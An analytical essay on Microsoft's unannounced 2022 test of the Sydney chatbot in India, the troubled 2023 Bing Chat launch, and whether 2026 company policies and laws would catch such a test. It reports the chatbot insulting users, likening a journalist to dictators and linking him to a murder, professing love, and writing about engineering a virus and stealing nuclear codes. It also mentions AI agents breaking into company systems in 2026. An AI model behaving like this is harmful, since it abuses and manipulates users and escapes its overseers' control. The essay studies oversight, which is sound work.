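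The long test in India may have given Microsoft false confidence. Parakhin said that Sydney had run for a year without complaints of this kind. But Microsoft received GPT-4 only in the summer of 2022, so Sydney must have used an older model for about half of that year, and probably for most of it. The older model's good record was weak evidence of how GPT-4 would behave.

If Kokotajlo's account is correct, members of the joint safety board (DSB) knew of strange behaviour before the launch, whether or not the Bing team did.

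### OpenAI's warning about the launch

Microsoft went ahead with the launch despite one warning, though apparently the warning was not about India. In June 2023 Tom Dotan and Deepa Seetharaman of the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had advised Microsoft to integrate its technology into Bing more slowly. HKCERT's *Microsoft launched Bing chatbot despite OpenAI warning it wasn't ready* quotes the Journal's description of the warning as being about "the perils of rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it more". OpenAI also said the chatbot might give "inaccurate or bizarre" replies, according to Roach's *Microsoft may have ignored warnings about Bing Chat's unhinged responses*.

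Several news sites repeated the story, but they all relied on the Journal, whose sources were unnamed people familiar with the partnership.

Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly warned Microsoft about rushing GPT-4 integration into Bing* places the warning in early 2023, after the India test of late 2022. The advice against the India test that Madhyamam Online reported would have to be an earlier warning.

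OpenAI could well have given both warnings, since anyone there who thought GPT-4 was not ready for a public launch would presumably have objected to an even earlier test on users. But the two stories are so similar that a later writer may have merged them, and the Journal's report is evidence only for the warning about the launch.

OpenAI's advice to train the model more may also help explain why the chatbot behaved so badly. The Princeton computer scientist Arvind Narayanan found it "utterly bizarre" that Microsoft had removed the guardrails OpenAI had given ChatGPT, according to *AI #1*, a blog post that collected the chatbot's failures. But if Gwern was right that Microsoft had started from a version of GPT-4 with little or no RLHF, the model never had those guardrails, and that advice would make sense.

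Microsoft also had commercial reasons to hurry. Business Standard's *Microsoft rushed Bing AI co-pilot despite warnings from OpenAI* (2023) says OpenAI gave Microsoft a few weeks' notice before it opened ChatGPT to the public. Some Microsoft employees feared ChatGPT would overshadow the new Bing, while others thought Bing could learn from how people used ChatGPT. ChatGPT came out on 30 November, so Microsoft probably heard about it around the time Gupta complained. When OpenAI advised Microsoft to slow down a couple of months later, some people at Microsoft may have discounted the advice because it came from a competitor, though this is only a guess.

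### What went wrong after the launch

Problems with the chatbot appeared within days. According to *AI #1*, it told Marvin von Hagen, who had published its rules on Twitter, "My rules are more important than not harming you". The argument over whether the year was still 2022 had begun when a user asked where the second *Avatar* film was showing. In a long exchange with Matt O'Brien of the Associated Press, the chatbot compared him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin and claimed to have evidence linking him to a murder in the 1990s. In an NPR interview carried in GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023), O'Brien said he knew that the program had no feelings but still found its hostility deeply unsettling.

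The best-known conversation took place on the evening of 14 February and lasted more than two hours. Roose (2023) described it in *A Conversation With Bing's Chatbot Left Me Deeply Unsettled*. He asked the chatbot about its "shadow self", Carl Jung's term for the part of the mind that people hide, and encouraged it to be as unfiltered as possible. It replied that it wanted to be free and alive. About an hour later it said that its name was Sydney and that it loved him. It told him that he was unhappily married, and it kept returning to its love for him even after he asked for help buying a garden rake.

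What seemed to be Microsoft's safety filter deleted the chatbot's message about engineering a deadly virus and stealing nuclear codes, but left its declarations of love on the screen. The filter seems to have worked, though a little late, on the kind of content Microsoft had prepared for.

Microsoft offered two explanations on 15 February in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post about the preview's first week. It wrote that the model could lose track of what it was answering in sessions of 15 or more questions, and that it tended to copy the tone of the person talking to it. Two days later, in another *The new Bing & Edge* post, on changes to chat, the company announced its first cap on session length, which was far below 15 turns (a turn is one question and one reply).

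| Date in 2023 | Turns per conversation | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | No cap | No cap |
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| 1 June | 30 | 300 |

Neowin's *Bing Chat increases individual chat turns sessions from 8 to 10* reported an increase in the turn limit in March, and Windows Central's *Bing Chat increases turn limit to 30* reported another in June. Microsoft also added a turn counter and let users choose between precise, balanced and creative replies.

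A cap on conversation length ends the exchange before the model has much of an argument to continue. Microsoft could apply it so quickly because it works without improving the model itself.

In its 21 February post *The new Bing and Edge*, Microsoft blamed a "handful of cases" in which long chats had confused the model. Long chats themselves were not so rare. Four days earlier, Microsoft had said that about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. At that rate, if the India test produced 10,000 conversations (an invented number), about 100 would have been that long. But Indian users had not joined a waiting list to try a famous new chatbot, and may have lost interest sooner.

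### Were the November failures of the same kind?

Microsoft blamed long conversations and provocative users. The exchanges from India fit only part of that explanation.

| Exchange | Length | What the user did |
|---|---|---|
| Gupta, November 2022 | Unknown | Compared Bing's AI unfavourably with a robot, then quarrelled with the chatbot |
| Dispute over Twitter's chief executive, December 2022 | Unknown | Corrected a factual mistake |
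| *Avatar* query, February 2023 | Apparently short | Asked about a film and corrected the year |
| O'Brien, February 2023 | Long | Asked the chatbot to explain itself |
| Roose, February 2023 | Over two hours | Deliberately tested its limits |

Gupta's conversation was adversarial. Windows Central linked the November complaints to the public chatbot's trouble in long conversations, but the forum post does not show how long Gupta had been chatting. The rudeness seems to have started with the comparison to the robot, so a cap of five turns might have shortened the quarrel without preventing the first insults.

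The dispute over Twitter is more troubling because the user was right, as was the user who asked about *Avatar*. Microsoft had assured people in its first-week post that the problem with tone "requires a lot of prompting so most of you won't run into it". But correcting a search engine about a date or a company's chief executive is ordinary. Someone who read the Indian thread before the launch could have learned that the chatbot sometimes became hostile to users who had not provoked it.

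### The case for testing with the public

The day after Roose's conversation, Kevin Scott told him that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Mehdi had defended testing on real users in the same way. Microsoft still held this view in May, when it announced more features for Bing and called real-world testing "critical to our success" (Microsoft, 2023).

The limited preview let Microsoft respond to the hostile replies within days, before it opened Bing Chat to everyone. The NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights would have preferred companies to keep such products in the lab until they are "fully tested and made safe", but a chatbot that can discuss anything may never reach that point.

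In Fortune, Mollman set Scott's remark beside Gupta's complaint. The complaint is consistent with his remark because it came from a live test on Bing users, not from a lab. If anything, it supports Scott and Mehdi, since public testing had exposed the fault eleven weeks before the launch. But the Bing team missed the complaint, so Microsoft learned nothing from it. Mehdi's argument is also stronger for an announced preview than for a quiet test.

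"Impossible" was too strong in any case. Microsoft wrote more carefully on 21 February that long, intricate chats were "not something we would typically find with internal testing". Its testers could have chatted for two hours, or simulated a user who starts an argument. Microsoft also had Tay to learn from, a Twitter chatbot that it released in 2016 and withdrew in less than a day after it began posting racist and sexist messages. Scott said on a podcast in February 2023 that Tay had pushed Microsoft to work on such problems.

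Semafor's reporter thought executives could be forgiven for missing a few forum posts, but not for forgetting that chatbots misbehave when users provoke them. That seems fair, since a company of Microsoft's size receives a huge number of complaints. Its mistake was having no clear way to pass them from the support forum to the engineers.

### What could an earlier review have changed?

Any answer is conjecture, because the DSB's deliberations are secret. The nearest thing to evidence is Frank Shaw's statement that reviewers approved the release of early 2023. If he was right, Bing Chat passed a review and still launched with no cap on long conversations. It is also odd that OpenAI, which shared the DSB, was warning Microsoft not to rush at about the same time. OpenAI's reviewers may have had doubts and approved the launch anyway, or the warning may have come from people outside the review.

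A review before the India test could not have used the test's findings. The DSB could have helped with the launch only by approving the test on condition that Microsoft collect the complaints and report back. The reviewers might then have seen Gupta's post in December and asked for a cap on conversations from the first day, which would have been a small concession for Microsoft. A delay for further training would have been much harder to get, because ChatGPT was already out and Microsoft was determined to launch.

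The DSB's members would also have had to take the insults seriously. The DSB reviewed models because of their capabilities, so its members were probably more worried about weapons and hacking than about a rude chatbot.

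## Would the rules of 2026 prevent such a test?

No rule in force in 2026 would reliably stop such a test in India. The joint safety board (DSB) could have shaped the 2022 test only if someone had told it beforehand, and most of the safeguards added since then also depend on advance notice. Microsoft's internal reviews would now have a fair chance of catching a similar test, and European law would make one legally risky in Europe.

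To compare the safeguards on the same facts, suppose a lab has trained a model more capable than any it has released, using more than 10²⁶ arithmetic operations, and a large partner has a copy. The partner puts the model into its search engine and shows it to 1 per cent of its users in India for a month, without announcing the test or telling the lab.

### The contract

Microsoft and OpenAI have revised their partnership several times since the board disputes of 2023. The revisions of October 2025 and April 2026 matter most here, because they deal with Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's models. The contracts are confidential, but the companies published summaries.

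According to Microsoft's (2025) summary of the October terms, the company has rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032. It also has rights to the weights and the fine-tuning code. Its separate rights to OpenAI's research, including models "intended for internal deployment or research only", last until 2030 or until an expert panel verifies that OpenAI has built AGI, whichever comes first. Microsoft could therefore have a claim to a model that OpenAI never meant to release, though the summary doesn't make clear whether Microsoft could show such a model to the public.

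Safety comes up once in the October summary. Microsoft's rights to models developed after AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails", which the companies did not define. The summary has no such condition for earlier models, including the one in the fixed case.

The April 2026 revision dealt mostly with money and exclusivity. Microsoft kept its licence to OpenAI's models and products through 2032, but other companies can now license them too, and OpenAI can sell its products through any cloud provider (Microsoft, 2026). The announcement contains nothing about safety reviews or tests before release. The full contract may require Microsoft to give notice of a test, since companies often leave such clauses out of a public summary.

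Neither announcement mentions the DSB or names a successor. As late as July 2024, Jason Kwon told senators that the DSB approved deployments, but it is unclear whether the two companies still convene it. Their more recent safety documents describe separate procedures at each company.

If the partner in the fixed case said nothing, the lab's main remedy would be to enforce whatever the contract contains. OpenAI could do that somewhat more easily than in 2022, because it depends less on Microsoft's cloud. But Microsoft held about 27 per cent of OpenAI's for-profit company in October 2025, and OpenAI had just agreed to buy another $250 billion of computing from it. A lab would hesitate to sue such a partner over a month-long experiment.

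### OpenAI's own checks

OpenAI's main safety policy is its Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how much they could add to severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it deploys a model that scores "High" or continues developing one that scores "Critical", according to its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025).

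OpenAI tightened its procedures after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a model to pass a safety review before each new stage. This rule would almost certainly apply if OpenAI itself wanted to show an unreleased model to users in India, however few.

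The rule is much less useful when a partner runs the test, because OpenAI's staff can't review a test they don't know about. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how it complies with Californian and European law, covers models "that OpenAI has deployed externally" and some internal uses. It doesn't mention Microsoft or tests by partners. OpenAI is aware of the general problem. Its 2025 report listed "unclear responsibilities in shared accountability models" among the risks the company watches for when other companies build on its technology.

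OpenAI also has a way to investigate incidents, which can begin with a user's complaint, a support ticket or a press report. But someone insulted by a search engine's chatbot would complain to the search company, as Gupta did, and the complaint would reach OpenAI only if the partner passed it on. Even then, a few abusive conversations would fall far below the severe harm that OpenAI's framework is designed to prevent, which means something like more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident.

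The Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the directors of OpenAI's nonprofit, sits above the staff. It was set up in May 2024, and in September Peters reported that it would have "the authority to delay a release until safety concerns are addressed". In February 2025 OpenAI (2025) described its task as overseeing "major model releases". Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign group critical of OpenAI, wrote that the committee supposedly has, in effect, a right of approval, including the power to halt a release.

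That is a stronger formal power than anyone is known to have used over the India test. But it is a power over OpenAI, and a partner that already has the weights can release a model without OpenAI. The committee could order OpenAI's managers to object, and perhaps to hold back the next model.

The committee also relies on the company's leaders to brief it on safety evaluations. OpenAI's directors had the same arrangement in 2022, and they learned of the India test when an employee mentioned it in passing. The committee could ask at every meeting whether any partner was using an unreleased model, but no public rule requires it to.

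### Microsoft's own checks

Microsoft would be running the test, so its rules matter most. Two sets of its rules might apply, and the one with the more promising name is less useful.

Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) covers models that could threaten national security or public safety. Microsoft screens each model for signs of dangerous capabilities several times, including just before deployment. If it finds any, it examines the model more closely, and senior executives or their delegates then decide whether to deploy it. Microsoft has promised to pause if it can't reduce a risk enough.

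It is doubtful whether the framework covers another company's model. Microsoft screens "any model that is in scope" of the frontier AI laws in the European Union, California and New York. Read literally, that could include a model from OpenAI. But Microsoft has a separate rule for screening models that it fine-tunes, whether its own or another company's, if the fine-tuning takes more than a third of the computing used to train the original. The framework mentions screening other companies' models only in that rule, which suggests that it doesn't otherwise cover them. Elsewhere Microsoft says the framework "governs first party frontier model development", meaning the development of its own models.

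To cross the threshold, Microsoft would have to fine-tune the model in the fixed case with over 3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than outside researchers think OpenAI used to train GPT-4 from scratch. Adapting a model for search takes a tiny fraction of that.

Microsoft's ordinary product reviews are more likely to catch the test. Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) states that staff reviewed nearly 2,500 generative AI products and features before release between July 2025 and June 2026. These reviews cover applications built on Microsoft's own models or other companies', as well as changes of model. The company's *2025 Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2025) notes that more product teams were submitting cases because they wanted to upgrade the model behind an existing application, which is very close to what the Bing team did when it moved Sydney to GPT-4.

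Microsoft has also written rules for the kind of behaviour that embarrassed it in 2023, when its chatbot told a journalist to leave his wife. Its new Sensitive Interactions Policy covers open-ended conversation and requires teams to prevent humanlike behaviour and help users avoid "emotional entanglement". Product teams must also have a process for collecting and sorting user complaints, which the Indian test lacked.

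A team that followed these rules would find it hard to repeat the India test by accident. But the process starts when employees answer questions about what they plan to release, so a team that sees its test as an experiment might never start it. Microsoft's published examples of limited releases don't settle whether the team would be wrong to see it that way, because they are previews that customers knew about. For instance, Microsoft offered its MAI-Thinking-1 model to selected customers first and opened Copilot Health to some adult users in the United States.

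The other gap is that Microsoft's reviewers work for Microsoft. They can stop a careless team, but if senior executives want the test to go ahead, Microsoft doesn't have to tell anyone outside the company. The DSB was meant to give OpenAI a say in that situation.

### Who watches a model outside the lab?

Outside experts now have more access to unreleased models than they had in 2022. In November 2026 OpenAI signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, which will assess its safety work from inside the company. The four groups can use some of the same internal resources as OpenAI's researchers, including source code and copies of models still in training, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

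Their first assessments concern models "during training and internal use", according to an OpenAI passage that thezvi quotes in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. He welcomed the choice of assessors but argued that the arrangement fell short of Altman's promise to give evaluators the same access as employees. The problem is simpler in the case considered here, because an assessor at OpenAI's offices has no view of a search engine run by Microsoft.

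Governments also test models before release. ITPro's *Microsoft joins competitors in handing over AI models for advanced testing* reports that Microsoft agreed in 2026 to let institutes in the United States and Britain evaluate its frontier models. These agreements are voluntary and cover Microsoft's models. Even if OpenAI had given the same institutes its unreleased model, they might know how dangerous it was but not that people in India were using it.

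The closest thing to official permission came in June 2026, when OpenAI was preparing a limited preview of GPT-5.6. Altman told employees that the US government would be "approving access customer by customer", according to a report described by SiliconANGLE (2026). Under this arrangement, the government could in principle refuse a partner. But the arrangement followed a government request and applied to one preview. It would help prevent such a test only if the lab or the partner told officials that the partner planned to show the model to its own users.

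Several incidents in 2026 suggest that close supervision is hard even when everyone has agreed to a test. AI models broke into the systems of real companies during security tests that involved an outside firm, Irregular. Nobody supervising those tests stopped the models in time. The tests examined what models could do to computer systems, so they are little help in estimating how often a search chatbot would go wrong. But the incidents show that a lab can't assume someone else is watching its model closely when another organisation is involved.

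OpenAI said in November that it now monitors its frontier models in "most internal and external deployment settings". The exceptions may well include copies that run on a partner's machines. If the partner instead reached the model through OpenAI's servers, OpenAI would see the traffic and could cut it off. This seems to me the most dependable safeguard because it doesn't rely on the partner's honesty, but OpenAI gives it up when it licenses the weights.

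### The law in the European Union

The EU's AI Act is the strictest of the laws considered here, but it would not apply to a test confined to users in India. Its duties for developers of general-purpose models begin when a company places a model on the European market.

If the partner chose Ireland instead, the result would be quite different. The argument goes as follows:

1. Under Article 3, a company places a model on the market when it first supplies it for use in the EU in the course of business, whether or not anyone pays. The article has no minimum number of users, so 1 per cent of Irish users should be enough.
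2. Article 2 exempts research and testing before that point, but it excludes "testing in real world conditions" from the exemption. A test on ordinary people who are using a search engine is about as real as conditions get.
3. Real-world tests can still avoid counting as a market release if they meet the conditions of Article 57 or Article 60. Article 57 is about test programmes supervised by a regulator. Article 60 is for listed high-risk uses such as hiring, and requires an approved plan and, in most cases, the informed consent of the people involved.
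4. An unannounced test of a search chatbot would meet neither set of conditions. It would therefore probably count as placing the model on the market.

The developer of a model this large would then have to assess and reduce its risks, keep technical documentation and report serious incidents. It would also have to notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model reaching the Act's threshold for "systemic risk", which is normally 10²⁵ operations used in training. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice also promise to send regulators a safety report before release. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to fine a developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is more, and to order it to withdraw a model.

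It is less clear which company would be responsible. The Act puts most of these duties on the model's provider, normally the company that developed it. But under guidelines the Commission published in 2025, a partner can become the provider if it builds the model into a product in the EU after the developer has clearly ruled out use there. A lab therefore has a good reason to rule out EU use in its contracts.

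A company could still run a secret test despite these rules, and the Commission would have to learn of it before it could act, perhaps from a complaint or an employee. But the company's lawyers would have a strong case for refusing to allow the test, which they may not have had in 2022.

### California and New York

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, took effect in January 2026. It covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. GPT-4 was probably trained with about a fifth of that number, so the law would not have covered the model Microsoft used in 2022, though the European threshold probably would have.

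A developer must publish a report on a new frontier model before or when it deploys the model. A large developer must include a summary of its assessment of catastrophic risks. The law's definition of "deploy" is relevant to this case. It means making a model available to a third party "for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model.

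On a strict reading, the lab deploys the model when it gives the partner a copy to build a product with. It would have to publish its report at that point, possibly months before any user saw the model. In 2022, that would have been in the summer, when OpenAI shared GPT-4 with Microsoft. A lab could argue that the partner had received the model mainly to evaluate it. It would probably prefer that reading, since few companies want to announce a model to their competitors half a year early.

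SB 53 puts its duties on whoever trained the model, so a partner that only tests it has nothing to report. California can't veto a deployment, but its attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation. That is little money for companies of this size, though a lawsuit also brings bad publicity. ITPro reported that the state sued OpenAI in November 2026 over the Hugging Face attack and what the state described as some 80 incidents of lost control. That case is about the behaviour of models and the company's culture, and an unannounced product test would raise different questions.

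SB 53 may matter more for people like Kokotajlo, who may have had no legal protection when he spoke out in 2024. The law now protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a violation of it to the attorney general. That would help if the lab had failed to publish a required report. Reporting a breach of a private agreement with a partner would still not be protected unless the breach also broke the law or posed a catastrophic danger.

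New York's RAISE Act does not take effect until 1 January 2027. An earlier version would have barred companies from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Amendments removed that ban and brought the act close to California's SB 53. Developers will have to report on new models and report safety incidents within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. Penalties for repeat violations can reach $3 million. The act adds very little for the fixed case, since it applies only to models with some connection to New York and, like SB 53, is aimed at the developer.

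### India's two weeks of permission

India briefly had a rule that closely fitted this case. On 1 March 2024, its Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology told online platforms in an advisory to get the government's explicit permission before making "under-testing" or unreliable AI models available to users in India. The partner in the fixed case would have needed this permission, which officials could have refused.

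The advisory caused an outcry among technology companies, and lawyers doubted that the ministry could create such a requirement without new legislation. A minister soon explained that it was meant for large platforms, not start-ups. On 15 March the ministry replaced the advisory with one that did not require permission. Platforms were still supposed to label unreliable models, and could use a pop-up to warn people.

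The India AI Governance Guidelines, which the ministry published in November 2025, continued in the same direction. They rely on existing laws and voluntary measures, propose a national database of AI incidents, and create no system for approving a model before release. The partner would still have to obey India's general laws, such as those on consumer protection and personal data, but would not need the government's consent to try a new model on the public.

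A permission system could slow down small Indian companies far more than Microsoft, and officials might not have the expertise to judge a model quickly, so there is a reasonable argument for not having one. But without one, India has less control over a repeat of the test than Ireland would have.

### What users would be told

Users in India in 2022 could see that they were talking to a chatbot, but Microsoft does not seem to have told them that the model was unreleased. They had no way to find out which company had made the model or whether anyone had approved its use.

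Most of the newer rules would not change this much.

| Rules | What users would learn |
|---|---|
| EU AI Act, if the test were in Europe | That they are dealing with an AI system, unless this is obvious |
| California's SB 53 | Nothing directly; the developer may owe a public report on its website |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Nothing directly; much the same public report |
| India's advisory of 1 March 2024, since replaced | That the model's answers may be unreliable |
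| India's advisory of 15 March 2024 | The same warning, preferably with a pop-up |

Of the warnings to users, only the Indian one concerns the model's quality, and even then users would not learn from it that the model was unreleased. A European company that tests a high-risk system under Article 60 must normally explain the test to participants and let them withdraw, but someone trying a search chatbot has no such right.

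The public report that California requires might have been of some use to Gupta, because it must include a way for the public to contact the developer. If OpenAI had been required to publish one in 2022, and Gupta had somehow known that OpenAI made the model, Gupta could have complained directly to OpenAI instead of to a support agent who had never heard of Sydney.
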